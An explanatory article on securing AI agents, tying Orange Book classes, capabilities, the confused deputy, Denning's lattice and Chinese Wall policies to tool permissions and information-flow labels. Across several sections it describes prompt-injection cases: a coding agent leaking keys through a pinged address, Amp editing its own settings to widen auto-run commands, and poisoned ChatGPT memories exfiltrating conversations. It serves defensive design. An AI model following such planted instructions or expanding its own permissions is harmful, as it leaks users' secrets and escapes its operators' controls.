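The same arithmetic can be applied roughly to an agent that has Secret files and corresponds with uncleared people. Someone who emails the agent has a programmable computer (3) and a two-way link that stores and forwards messages (2). If the agent may act on whatever the email contains, the sender is close to having full programming (3), and Landwehr and Lubbes recommended the higher score in doubtful cases. The system risk is then 8, and their full table gives B3. If the agent only sends outsiders fixed notices and never reads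 their replies, the scores are 3, 1 and 1, and the requirement falls to B1/B2. An office could therefore lower the requirement by limiting what outsiders can make the agent do, without changing how any file is classified.

Both the Center's index and the Navy method would still miss much of what worries people about agents. Landwehr and Lubbes measured the risk of unauthorised disclosure. They included user capability because a person who can program a computer has more ways to attack it and extract secrets. An assistant that can delete accounts might expose no secret data, in which case the table would require C2 at most.

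### The requirements in practice

The 1988 directive required systems that needed at least C2 protection to have C2 features by 1992. Departments could substitute other safeguards, such as physical controls, where new security features would be too expensive or disruptive. For systems that needed more than C2, officials set a timetable case by case.

Requiring B3 for a certain combination of data and users did not ensure that anyone would build a B3 system, and few products ever reached the higher classes. Lipner (2015), in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*, counts 76 evaluations between 1984 and 1998, including repeat evaluations of the same products. Only 15 were at B2 or above, and four of those were at A1. Lipner, who reviewed the Orange Book before its publication, attributes the shortage largely to weak demand from government and other customers.

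The stricter controls were also hard to work with. In one Navy experiment, a system that enforced label rules on military messages proved almost unusable. Developers could make such systems practical by exempting trusted programs from the rules, but the exemptions weakened the mathematical case that the systems were secure. Lipner concludes that the Orange Book's drawbacks appear to outweigh its benefits. Most major vendors sought C2 evaluations for their operating systems, and the features C2 required later became common. Lipner leaves open whether vendors would have added them anyway. The Navy experiment is a warning for designers of agent safeguards, since handling email is one of the first jobs people give agents.

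### Why a language model cannot enforce the rules

The Orange Book's classes rate the trusted computing base, the hardware and software that enforce the security policy. At class B3 and above, the trusted computing base includes a reference monitor, a component that checks every access, resists tampering and is small enough to test and analyse. The Center's index and the Navy method both determine how much confidence officials need in the trusted computing base.

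Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) point out in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that a language model can produce different outputs from the same prompt, and that nobody can prove it will always apply a policy correctly. A model that denies unauthorised access 99% of the time still fails 1% of the time, and an attacker can search for the inputs that get through. Conventional enforcement code also has flaws, and Lipner notes that officially evaluated products later fared no better under attack than others. Still, engineers can check such code against a precise specification, which they cannot do with a language model.

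Telling the assistant never to email the personnel file would not count as enforcement in the Orange Book's sense, because untrusted text in the same input can override the instruction, as *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) points out. Using a second model to check the first does not fully solve the problem, because the second model still reads text that the agent controls.

The 1985 approach can still work if the model counts as an application, the Center's term for any part of a system that does not enforce the policy. The required class would then apply to the software that allows or blocks each tool call. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends much the same division. Its trusted part consists of the operating system, the isolation mechanisms, the policy and a reference monitor. The model is outside the trusted part, and designers treat it as a possible attacker, just as they design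 an operating system to withstand hostile programs.

Some developers are now building reference monitors for agents with a level of proof similar to class A1's. *Tether* (2026) describes one for agents that work through a computer's command line. Its policy engine is written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs, and the verified policy compiles directly into the monitor that runs. A1 required formal verification only of a system's design. Early drafts of the Orange Book included a class A2 that extended verification to the source code, but the final version left this as a speculative possibility.

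Even a verified monitor must be able to determine what an action will do. According to *Tether*, earlier monitors for agents assume that each action is a structured request with a known meaning and an explicit target. Terminal commands are often harder to interpret. Claude Code, for example, used to ask for approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown destinations, but it ran "ping", which tests a network connection, without asking. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes how an instruction hidden in a code file could make the agent read secret keys and put them in the web address it pinged. The computer would then send the keys to the attacker's server when it looked up the address.

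## What can tool permissions limit, and what do they miss?

A monitor that checks each tool call needs rules for deciding which calls to allow. These rules usually start from least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the permissions its job requires. To email the client, the security team's assistant needs permission only to read the advisory and send one message to one address. Operating systems record such permissions in two main ways, and the choice between them matters when a stranger's text can influence a program.

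### Access lists and capabilities

An access list names the people who may use a resource. The personnel file's list names Ana and Ben. When a program tries to open the file, the operating system checks which user the program is running for. The program can use everything that user may use, at any time, without specifying which permission it is relying on. Security engineers call this ambient authority. It lets an assistant running under Ana's account open the personnel file during any task.

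Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn described the alternative in *Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations* (1966). In their design, each running program has a list of capabilities. A capability identifies one resource and the actions the program may perform on it. The operating system keeps the list, so the program cannot forge an entry. The program can, however, grant capabilities to programs it starts.

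The holder can also narrow a capability before passing it on. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) calls this attenuation and lists scope, time, resource and action as things to restrict. Ana could give the assistant a capability to read the advisory for the next hour but not change it. Without a capability for the personnel file, the assistant could not read it even if it knew the file's name.

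### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) shows how ambient authority goes wrong, using a slightly embellished incident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Its customers could use a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run. The compiler had permission to write to files in a system directory so that it could record statistics about its use. The company's billing records were in the same directory.

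Customers could name a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one customer named the billing file. The compiler had permission to write to that file, so the operating system opened it, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

The compiler had the right to change the billing file only so that it could do its work for Tymshare, and the customer had no such right. But the compiler could not indicate whose authority it was using for a particular write. With capabilities, the customer would have had to supply a capability for the output file instead of a name, and the customer had none for the billing file.

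An agent can become a confused deputy just by reading its user's email. In an example from Surapani and colleagues, a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains an instruction to make a payment. The agent passes the instruction to a second agent that handles finance, without mentioning that the task was only to read. The finance agent calls the payment tool with a valid credential. The payment service can check the credential, but not whether the instruction came from a stranger's email.

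*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar attack on AIOS-AutoGen, a system in which several agents share messages. The researchers added a search agent with hidden instructions to ask, before each search, for the front door to be unlocked. The search agent had no access to the lock, but the smart-lock agent received its message and opened the door. The attack also worked when the search agent had no hidden instructions and the instruction came from a page it had retrieved.

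### How agents get permissions now

Many agents reach services such as Gmail through OAuth, a protocol that lets users give an application limited access without revealing their passwords. These limits are called scopes, such as permission to read files. Surapani and colleagues point out that a scope like this does not specify which documents the task concerns, who may receive them or how many calls the agent may make.

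Scopes can also be much broader than an application needs. *OAuthHub* (2026) examined Slack's add-on for Google Drive, which creates files and changes who can see them. The add-on requests permission to see, edit, create and delete all of the user's Drive files.

A developer also chooses which tools to give an agent. According to Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, companies typically provide credentials for every tool the agent's role might need, and the agent keeps them during every task. Skills, which are bundles of instructions and code that extend what an agent can do, can also bring excess permissions. *SkillScope* (2026) found that 6,590 of 68,312 published skills were over-privileged.

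Choosing the tools does not control how an agent uses them. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and Stripe's agent toolkit, three sets of software for building agents. All three let developers restrict the list of tools, but by default none checked whether the user had authorised each call with its particular arguments, the values the model fills in. (The title uses "capability" to mean a tool, not a token of the kind that Dennis and Van Horn described.)

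An attack on the coding agent Devin shows why it matters which arguments an agent can pass to a tool. Devin had a tool that opened a port, a numbered connection point on its computer, to the internet so that people could test software. Christodorescu and colleagues describe how a hostile web page made Devin start a server that exposed all its files, then use the tool to make that server public. A rule limiting the tool to certain ports could have stopped this. Removing the tool would have too, but it would also have prevented legitimate testing.

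Short-lived tokens limit how long an agent keeps its access, which helps if someone steals a credential, but a token may still be valid after the task ends. Surapani and colleagues note that a call that is appropriate as the first step of a task may be inappropriate as the fiftieth. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, recommends starting with minimal scopes and requesting more when needed.

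All these permissions have to be stored where the agent cannot change them. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an injection that made Amp, another coding agent, edit its own settings file to expand the list of commands it could run automatically.

### Working out what a task needs

Ji and colleagues define least privilege for an agent as taking only actions in the smallest set that would complete the user's request. The set also specifies the arguments of each call. But nobody has a list of these actions when the task begins. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to comment on one issue in a software project. The agent needs only to open that issue and write in its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the permissions have to change while the issue's untrusted text is still in the context window.

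*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) derives permissions from the scopes that services already publish. It sits between the agent and the services and keeps the user's credentials away from the agent. It groups tool calls by scope and treats a scope that covers more calls as more sensitive. When the agent submits a plan, a solver finds the least-privileged set of scopes that covers it. The user approves any new permissions, much as they would for a phone app, and MiniScope rejects calls outside the approved permissions.

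Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope with invented requests to ten real services, including Gmail, Slack and Dropbox. MiniScope added 1–7% to the running time. When language models chose the permissions instead, proprietary models scored 70–83% for finding the minimum permissions needed, and open-source models scored 20–34%. MiniScope's solver also identified six real connectors that had more permissions than they needed.

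MiniScope can't be more precise than the scopes it uses. An agent with permission to read email for one invoice can read the rest of the inbox, and Zhu and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks that stay within an approved scope. A task may also have no single minimum set of scopes. An agent might be able to get the same document through a mail scope or a file-storage scope, and neither scope includes the other. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that MiniScope uses a cost model to choose in such cases, and that the MiniScope paper does not discuss whether the answer is unique.

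*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) limits both which tools an agent can call and what arguments it can pass to them. A language model reads the user's request and writes a policy listing the calls to allow, and ordinary software blocks everything else. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. Completing the list requires sending a summary of recent emails over Slack, so the model proposes adding tools to read the emails and send a Slack message. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model restricts the message to that recipient.

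The model might also propose a change because of an injection, such as permission to forward the inbox to a stranger. Progent therefore compares each new policy with the old one using an SMT solver, a program that determines whether logical conditions can hold together. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, the new policy P′ takes effect automatically only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

This means that P′ allows nothing that P did not. Any expansion needs approval from a person or from a rule set in advance.

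With GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer, Progent cut successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo. On Agent Security Bench, another set of simulated tasks with planted injections, it cut them from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agent completed about as many harmless tasks as before. Every proposed policy expansion was accepted in these tests, so they mostly measure how well the model wrote the policies, not how much the approval step helped. When a person with good security awareness reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no AgentDojo attack succeeded. Only 6% of policy updates were expansions.

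Progent helped less when the agent's model was harder to fool. Attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded 6.8% of the time without Progent and 0.5% with it. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (March 2026) warned that hostile text in a tool's result could make Progent's update step loosen the policy. The solver check in the May 2026 version of Progent addresses this, as long as the approver refuses the bad expansions.

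The policy in the Slack example fixes the recipient but allows any text in the message. A similar rule for the client's email would allow both a summary of the advisory and a copy of the partner's report if the address was correct. To tell them apart, the software would have to account for what the agent had read earlier.

### Sensitivity labels on tools

In *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows*, a master's thesis at Brown University, Ntousakis (2026) proposes SAMOS, which labels tools instead of every document. Each tool is labelled high or low for the confidentiality of what it reads, and separately for the confidentiality of the places it writes to. Optional annotations list the files, network addresses and programs the tool needs. All tool calls pass through a gateway, which keeps a confidentiality level for the session and updates it after each call.

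Ntousakis applies SAMOS to an attack on GitHub's MCP server. A user asks an agent to handle the issues in a public code repository, and one issue contains an instruction to read the owner's other repositories and publish information from them. Reading the public issues sets the session's level to low. When the agent then tries to open a private repository, whose level is high, the gateway blocks the call.

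The same rule would stop a developer's agent from reading a public bug report and then fixing the bug in private code. Ntousakis suggests using a separate session for work at the other level, but the agent would then lose some of the context. If a tool can open both public and private repositories, either the tool must report a repository's level to the gateway before opening it, or the developer must split the tool in two. The GitHub case is the only test of SAMOS, and Ntousakis doesn't report how many attacks were stopped or how many tasks were completed.

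Two levels are also too few for the security team. The partner's report and the personnel file would both come from tools labeled high, so the labels could not stop the assistant from copying part of the personnel file into a confidential folder that the whole team can read.

SEAgent, the framework that Ji and colleagues published in January 2026, describes tools in more detail. It uses mandatory access control, in which central rules apply whatever the individual user or program would prefer. Each tool has five labels:

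- its object, which is local, external or physical
- its action, which is read, write or execute
- its sensitivity, which is low, moderate or high according to how serious the operation's effects could be
- the integrity of its results, which is trusted or unfiltered
- the privacy of its results, which is general or personal

SEAgent also graphs how information moves between users, agents, tools and databases in each round of work, and checks the graph against rules for dangerous paths. For example, one rule blocks a path from an unfiltered external source to a moderately or highly sensitive tool that writes or executes. Another blocks email after the agent has used a highly sensitive tool that returns personal data. If no rule matches, SEAgent allows the call, whereas Progent blocks calls by default.

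No attack succeeded against SEAgent on AgentDojo, while 39.14% succeeded against an unprotected agent. SEAgent also stopped every attack on InjecAgent, a second collection of injection tests. Ji and colleagues had no large benchmark for the smart-lock attack and others like it, so they showed the defence working on a single case.

SEAgent's effect on ordinary work was measured with API-Bank, a set of harmless tasks. In one version, the agent received each task as a single request. In the other, it had to continue a conversation, using a memory component that selects which earlier messages to bring back. The table shows the percentage of correct tool calls.

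| Tools needed | Single request, unprotected | Single request, SEAgent | Conversation, unprotected | Conversation, SEAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.33% | 74.73% | 75.82% | 77.78% |
| 2 | 79.27% | 71.34% | 74.39% | 50.00% |
| 3 or more | 63.43% | 67.91% | 66.67% | 77.78% |

The drop on two-tool tasks is large, though Ji and colleagues describe the overall loss in conversations, from 72.97% to 68.29%, as modest. SEAgent also wrongly blocked two single-request tasks. In both, the agent had read Wikipedia before recording health data or booking an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted in practice, though anyone can edit most of its pages.

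The security team would have the same trouble. Its assistant reads an advisory from the public web and then emails a client. If the team rated the email tool's sensitivity as moderate, SEAgent's first rule would block the email, even though it contained only public information. The team could add an exception for the advisory's website, but an attacker who could edit the page would also benefit from the exception.

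### Passing permissions to sub-agents

Agents often divide a task among sub-agents. Surapani and colleagues, who reviewed 89 sources on agent authorisation, want authority to shrink or stay the same at each handoff, so that a sub-agent asked for a summary cannot write to the database. In practice, the main agent may pass on only part of the user's request, along with a credential that identifies the software but not the user or the task.

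Capabilities suit delegation because the main agent can narrow one before handing it to a sub-agent. Macaroons, a kind of access token, let each holder add restrictions such as a deadline or a permitted recipient. In *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026), a runtime for long-running agents, delegation can preserve or narrow a capability but never widen it. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) applies a similar idea to coding agents. Its software sets a ceiling on permissions before the agent sees any repository text or tool output, so a prompt injection in either cannot raise the ceiling. Sub-agents derive their authority from that ceiling.

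These restrictions work only if the service receiving the call can interpret them. Surapani and colleagues find no shared vocabulary for describing an agent's task across frameworks and organisations. A service can easily check a deadline, but there is no standard way to write a restriction such as "only for the client's summary".

### What permitted calls add up to

An agent can also learn restricted information by combining the results of permitted calls. Suppose the assistant may look up total pay for groups of employees but not individual salaries. It could work out Ana's salary by subtracting the total for her nine teammates from the total for the whole team. Database researchers have studied such attacks for decades. Agents make the problem harder because they combine calendars, messages and documents written in ordinary language, and no formula lists everything a reader could infer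 from them. US officials can classify a compilation of unclassified items because the items may reveal more together than they do separately.

Surapani and colleagues propose seven requirements for agent authorisation and find that the requirement to limit accumulated information is the least satisfied. None of the mechanisms they reviewed limits what an agent learns over a series of calls based on its assigned task. Checking each call separately cannot detect when an agent exceeds such a limit, so people may discover it only when they examine the logs afterwards.

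Some measures address part of the problem. Noyan proposes banning certain combinations of permissions. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) describes checking a company's agents before deployment for dangerous combinations spread across several of them. Agent libOS limits the number of calls and bytes an agent may use. But a ban covers only combinations that someone foresaw as dangerous, and a limit on volume would not stop the salary calculation, which takes two short queries.

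### Where an API key may go

Even a single permitted read can lead to a leak. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that uploads a packaged program to a server. The server requires an API key, a secret string that proves the caller has access. The agent needs to read the key, so an access rule allows it. But that rule does not limit where the agent can send the key next. The agent could send it to the server as intended, or put it in a public code comment, an email or a web address that an attacker controls.

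Removing the other tools would prevent some of these leaks, but a coding agent usually needs a command line and a network connection. Christodorescu and colleagues describe another attack on Devin, in which a planted instruction made the agent use its ordinary command-line and browsing tools to send secrets to a destination that should not have received them.

For an API key, a better-designed permission can solve much of the problem. The agent needs to use the key but doesn't need to see it, so a separate program could hold the key and offer the agent a single action, such as uploading a specific package to a specific server. The agent would then hold something close to a capability in Dennis and Van Horn's sense, and a prompt injection could not make it reveal a key it has never seen. MiniScope already keeps users' credentials away from the model in a similar way.

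That solution does not work when the agent has to read the secret itself, as when Ana asks for a summary of the personnel file. Christodorescu and colleagues call access control a gate, because it either allows or denies access to a resource, and contrast it with information-flow control, which tracks the data afterwards. Zhang builds both into Agent libOS, so a call that sends data out must pass one check on whether the agent may perform the operation and another on whether the recipient may receive the data. Even if Ana's assistant had permission to read the file and email the client, the second check would still have to stop it from emailing the file's contents to the client.

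## What happens when data of different sensitivity share a context window?

To keep the personnel file out of the client's inbox, the check on outgoing data must determine whether any of an email's text came from the file. Software can no longer do this once a model has read the file alongside other documents. Computer scientists working on military systems in the 1970s developed a cautious rule of treating any result as if it might contain everything that went into it. This rule is often far too strict for agents, but not strict enough for some combinations of data.

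### Reading up and writing down

Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, presented the first results of a project to define computer security mathematically. Landwehr (1981), in *A Survey of Formal Models for Computer Security*, boils the finished model down to two rules:

- No reading up: users may not read information classified above their clearance.
- No writing down: users may not lower the classification of information, for example by copying Secret text into an unclassified file.

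The first rule provided most of the protection needed for paper documents, because a pencil cannot copy a document without its user's knowledge, as a computer program can. In an example from Landwehr, a program displays a document for a cleared user and secretly makes a copy for the program's author. If the program cannot write to a lower level, the copy stays at the document's level, where an uncleared author cannot read it. An agent that follows a planted instruction can do the same damage, even if everyone who wrote its software was honest.

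Biba extended the model to integrity by reversing its rules. In the strict version, a program may read only data at least as trustworthy as itself and change only data no more trustworthy than itself. An assistant trusted to delete accounts could never open a web page. A less strict version, the low-water mark, lets the program read anything but lowers its integrity to that of the least trusted thing it has read. The assistant could open the advisory, but could not delete accounts afterwards until someone restarted it.

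### Denning's lattice

Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, replaced separate rules for reading and writing with a single relation. A → B means that information in class A may flow into class B. Information flows from one item to another whenever it affects the other's value, even if nothing is copied word for word. Denning derives the properties of the relation from what consistency requires:

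- A → A, since copying a value onto itself reveals nothing.
- If A → B and B → C, then A → C. Otherwise a program could do in two steps what it may not do in one.
- If A → B and B → A, then A and B are the same class, because anything in one could move to the other.

The join of two classes, written A ⊕ B, is the least restrictive class that both may flow into. If A and B may both flow into another class C, then A ⊕ B may flow into C as well. A finite set of classes with a lowest class and a join for every pair forms a lattice.

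The join of Confidential and Secret is Secret. In other lattices, the join can be stricter than either label. In Denning's example, a system holds medical, financial and criminal records, and a document that combines medical and financial information may go only to places approved for both.

If a program computes a value from items with classes A₁ to Aₙ and writes it to a place with class B, the write is secure only if

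A₁ ⊕ A₂ ⊕ … ⊕ Aₙ → B

The join is the same whatever the program does with the items. Adding two salaries, comparing them and printing them side by side all produce results of the same class.

### Why a model's output takes the join of its whole context

In ordinary software, Denning's rule can be fairly precise. When a compiler reaches the instruction d := a + b × c, it can determine that d depends on a, b and c, so it combines their three classes and can ignore the hundreds of other values the program holds at the time.

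A language model has nothing similar to inspect. It generates its answer from all the text in its context window, and an item can affect the answer without appearing in it. Suppose the advisory lists five flaws, and the partner's report reveals that attackers are already exploiting the third. The assistant might put the third flaw first in its summary for the client. That order would disclose something from the report even if every word of the summary came from the public advisory.

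Costa and colleagues therefore label each model response with the join of the labels on all the messages and tool descriptions the model received. Their software can label each field of a tool's result separately, so an email's subject line and body can have different labels. If the model reads the whole result, however, its response takes the join of all the fields' labels.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls tracking labels through a model an open problem and suggests three approaches. The first is to replace fixed labels with estimates of how much information an output carries about each input. Such estimates would help with long documents, but even a small leak can be serious, since a password is only a few characters long. The second is to remove or alter an input, run the model again and measure how its actions change. This takes extra computation and reveals only the effects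 of the changes tested. The third is to understand the model's internal workings well enough to trace information through a simpler algorithm that stands in for it.

Software can also look for known values in what the agent sends out. *Kairos* describes a monitor that does this at the boundary of the agent's virtual machine. The monitor ignores capitalization and spacing when it compares text, so it would catch an API key pasted into a web address, but it would miss a salary written out in words. Its developers assume that the agent does not deliberately disguise what it copies.

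### The client's email

The join is easy to calculate when each label is a reader set, which lists the people who may read an item. The join is the intersection of the lists, so an agent may email text derived from several items only if every recipient is on every item's list.

Anyone may read the advisory. To keep the example simple, assume that all of the organisation's staff need the partner's report, so they may all read it. Only Ana and Ben, who are both staff, may read the personnel file. If the assistant has opened all three documents, the label on its output is

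Everyone ∩ Staff ∩ {Ana, Ben} = {Ana, Ben}

The client is not in this set, so the check blocks the summary, even though the summary needs only public text and even if the assistant opened the personnel file an hour earlier for an unrelated task.

If the assistant does not read the personnel file, the result is Everyone ∩ Staff = Staff. Any colleague can then receive the summary, but the client still cannot.

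| Documents in the context window | Who may receive the output | Email to the client | Email to a colleague | Email to Ana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory | Everyone | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Advisory and partner's report | Staff | Blocked | Allowed | Allowed |
| Advisory and personnel file | Ana and Ben | Blocked | Blocked | Allowed |
| All three | Ana and Ben | Blocked | Blocked | Allowed |

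The order of the work also matters. If the assistant emails the client before opening the personnel file, both steps succeed. If it opens the file first, the email fails, even though the user asked for the same things.

Reader sets can also become empty. If the assistant then opened a file that only a third colleague, Chloe, may read, no one would be on every list, and the assistant could not email its output to anybody. Costa and colleagues check tool calls in this way but treat replies to the user as harmless, which is reasonable when the user may read everything the agent opens. If a team shared the assistant, its replies would need the same check.

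### Adding integrity

The advisory's reader set doesn't show that the page is the most likely source of an injection. A company that matched its safeguards to confidentiality labels would therefore apply the lightest safeguards just when the assistant was most exposed to an attacker.

Costa and colleagues give each item a second label, for integrity. The simplest version marks items as trusted or untrusted, and anything derived from a mixture is untrusted. A more detailed version lists everyone who could have written the item. When items are combined, the new list is the union of the originals, since anyone who could have written either source could have influenced the result. The combined item can therefore have more possible writers than either source, as well as fewer permitted readers.

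The advisory is public and untrusted, while the personnel file is secret and trusted. Their join is secret and untrusted, which is the worst combination in the lattice, and neither document has it alone. An assistant that has read both holds secret data and may also be influenced by text from an untrusted source.

With both labels, the software can enforce two rules. The integrity rule allows consequential actions only when no untrusted data has influenced them, and the confidentiality rule allows information to go only to people who may read it. By itself, the confidentiality rule keeps the personnel file from reaching an outsider, but it does not stop an injection from making the assistant delete an account, for example. With the integrity rule alone, information could still reach the wrong people, but only when the assistant had read nothing untrusted. Costa and colleagues suggest treating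 such a release as intentional, which seems generous because they also point out that models misinterpret users' requests even when all the data is trusted.

Applied strictly, the integrity rule blocks the client's email in every row of the table, because the assistant has read an untrusted web page. The assistant can complete the task only if the software can separate the user's decision to send an email from the text of the email, which came from the page.

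### Label creep

Within a session, the label on a context window can only become more restrictive. ADEPT-50, which the System Development Corporation built in the late 1960s and installed at several sites in the Pentagon, had the same property because it used what Landwehr describes as a high-water mark. When a user created a file, the system gave it the highest level of any file the user had opened since logging in, along with all of those files' categories. If someone opened a Secret file and then typed up a lunch rota in the same session, the system would have labeled the rota at least Secret.

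This steady rise is called label creep, and Landwehr warns that it harms secrecy as well as convenience. If a system routinely overclassifies files, people will routinely downgrade them, and a mistaken or malicious downgrade will be harder to notice among the legitimate ones. Similarly, if an agent's context is nearly always marked as secret, whoever approves exceptions would do so routinely and be less likely to notice a bad one.

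ADEPT-50 raised the labels on new files but not on existing ones. Denning notes that a program with Top Secret clearance could therefore copy Top Secret data into an existing unclassified file. Designers of agents could easily leave the same gap if they labelled every new document correctly but let the agent edit an existing public web page.

*Kairos* argues against giving each action the labels of everything the agent has read, because this would probably hold up nearly every action after the first untrusted document, including harmless ones such as saving a summary of a downloaded paper. Its monitor instead tracks individual values, and asks a second model about any action whose important values it cannot trace to a trusted source. When the monitor refused those actions outright, the agent completed 42.7% of harmless AgentDojo tasks, down from 85.1%, and attacks succeeded about as often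 as before. Even a method designed to avoid label creep can therefore halve the number of harmless tasks an agent completes if no reviewer can approve exceptions.

Exceptions only partly solve the problem in long tasks. When the second model lets an action through, the values in it keep their old labels, so the monitor also holds the next action that uses them. The developers measured the effect on AgentDyn, a set of open-ended tasks with planted prompt injections. Tasks kept 90% of their usefulness when they had to continue past one held action, and 62% when they had to continue past two or more.

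Other designs avoid label creep by keeping restricted text out of the main context window. The simplest clears the window between tasks. Christodorescu and colleagues describe this as secure, but with the drawback that the agent loses everything it has learnt.

Label creep also affects how strong an agent's safeguards should be. If a company tied the safeguards' strength to the label on the context window, reading the personnel file once would put the assistant under the heaviest safeguards for the rest of the session, even when searching the public web for another advisory.

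### Labels that outlast the session

Clearing the context window removes the labels safely only if the agent has not saved anything, such as an unlabelled note about the personnel file. *Kairos* prevents such unlabelled notes by giving every file the agent writes the merged labels of everything it read beforehand, including in earlier sessions. Microsoft's Copilot similarly gives a new document the label of its sources.

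The monitor therefore tracks individual values when the agent acts, but falls back on the join when the agent saves a file. The lunch rota would again get the label of the morning's Secret file, and any later session that opened it would take on that label too. If an agent loads all its saved notes at the start of each session, a single note about the personnel file would restrict every session to Ana and Ben.

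Integrity labels need to persist as well. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* examines an attack on ChatGPT's Mac app, which could save "memories" about a user for later conversations. An attacker used a web page or document to plant instructions in these memories. From then on, the app sent the user's conversations to the attacker's server by loading an invisible image whose web address contained the text, even if the user had visited the page only once. If the app had stored the memory with an untrusted label, a rule on outgoing requests could have stopped the later leaks.

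Labelling everything that an agent writes still misses what a reader can learn when the agent writes nothing. Denning calls this an implicit flow and shows how it can pass between two programs that run one after the other. Here, a is a secret that is either true or false, and b and c start with the lowest label:

- The first program sets c to false. If a is false, it then sets c to true.
- The second program sets b to false. If c is false, it then sets b to true.

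If a is true, the first program leaves c false, and c keeps its low label. The second program then sets b to true, also with a low label. If a is false, c becomes true and b stays false. Either way, b ends up equal to a, and anyone may read b. The first program's label rose when it read the secret value of a, but the system discarded that label when the program ended.

An agent could leak a secret in the same way. Suppose the assistant reads the personnel file and adds a name to next year's public rota only if that employee is staying. Anyone who reads the rota in a later session can work out from a missing name who is leaving, but the software has nothing to label because leaving out a name involves no write. Costa and colleagues accept this kind of leak. Their guarantee covers the data that tool calls carry, but not what an observer could infer from which calls the agent makes. To prevent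 that, they would have to ban nearly every outside action after the agent had read anything secret.

### Harmless items that are sensitive together

The join can also be too permissive, because a combination is often more sensitive than its parts. In Landwehr's example, a photograph of the Statue of Liberty and a caption that reads "Location of secret Particle Beam Weapon" are each unclassified, but together they might be Top Secret.

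The US rule on compilations allows unclassified items to be classified when combined, but only if the connection between them itself meets the standard for classification. A person therefore has to judge what harm the combination could do. This can't be calculated from the items' labels, because combining unclassified labels always gives an unclassified label.

Denning's model can represent these combinations if someone identifies them beforehand. For example, the owner of a database that holds a list of names and a list of salaries could set a stricter class for the pairs that link each name to a salary. This is practical for a database with a few known columns, but not for the ordinary prose that agents read.

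Suppose a public advisory describes a flaw in a particular firewall, and a client's public job advert lists experience with that firewall. Anyone may read either document, so the join of their sensitivity labels lets the assistant send a summary of both to anyone. The summary would point attackers to a company that may be vulnerable.

Language models are good at drawing such connections. Robin Staab and colleagues at ETH Zurich showed this in *Beyond Memorization* (2023) by giving models real Reddit comments and asking them to infer personal details, such as where each writer lived and how much they earned. GPT-4's first guess was right about 85% of the time. In one of the paper's illustrations, a writer complains about waiting for a "hook turn", a way of turning at a junction that is strongly associated with Melbourne. A sensitivity label would have correctly marked that comment as public,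 even though it hinted at where the writer lived.

People could always make such inferences, but they rarely had time to make many. In 1981, Landwehr worried that a single database query could combine information from more sources than anyone could search by hand. An agent with a search tool can do this with ordinary text, and its user does not need to know which sources to combine.

### Letting past reading limit future reading

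Financial firms had a way to prevent some dangerous combinations of data long before agents existed. A market analyst who has seen one company's confidential plans must not advise that company's competitors. Brewer and Nash turned this rule into a formal model in *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (1989). At the time, the UK Stock Exchange's requirements for such rules had the authority of law.

The model sorts files by company and groups competing companies into conflict-of-interest classes. A user may open a file only if it concerns a company whose files they have already opened, or if it belongs to a conflict class from which they have opened nothing. Suppose a firm holds files on Bank A, Oil Company A and Oil Company B. A new analyst may start with any of them. After opening a file on one oil company, the analyst may still open files on Bank A but not on the other oil company.

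When the analyst opens the first file, the labels on Oil Company B's files stay the same. Access depends on the analyst's history, so the system has to record who has opened what. Brewer and Nash argued that the Bell-LaPadula model cannot represent this dependence on history, because it fixes each person's permissions in advance. Sandhu (1992) replied in *Lattice-Based Enforcement of Chinese Walls* that a lattice can enforce the policy, provided the system distinguishes users from the programs that run for them.

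Limiting what users can read is not enough. One analyst might have access to Oil Company A and Bank A, and another to Oil Company B and Bank A. If the first copied Oil Company A's plans into a Bank A file, the second could read them there. Brewer and Nash therefore forbid users to write to one company's files if they can read confidential information about another company. The rule exempts information that the firm has disguised so that nobody can tell which company it concerns. Taken literally, the rule bars an analyst who has opened confidential files on two companies from writing to either company's files. An agent under the same rule could read about two clients but could not update either client's records.

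Similar advice for agents followed an attack on GitHub's MCP server that security researchers demonstrated in 2025 and Ntousakis later used to test SAMOS. An instruction planted in a public issue made an agent publish information from the owner's private repositories, using only access the owner had given it. One recommendation was to limit an agent to one repository per session.

This amounts to a Chinese Wall with every repository in a single conflict class. It stops the dangerous combination from forming, whereas the join lets the agent read both repositories and then restricts what it may do. The wall is easier to enforce because the software only has to check a repository's name, not trace where a piece of text came from. But it rules out ordinary jobs such as updating two repositories that depend on each other. It also doesn't help if the hostile text and the secrets are in the same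 repository, as they could be in a private one where customers report bugs.

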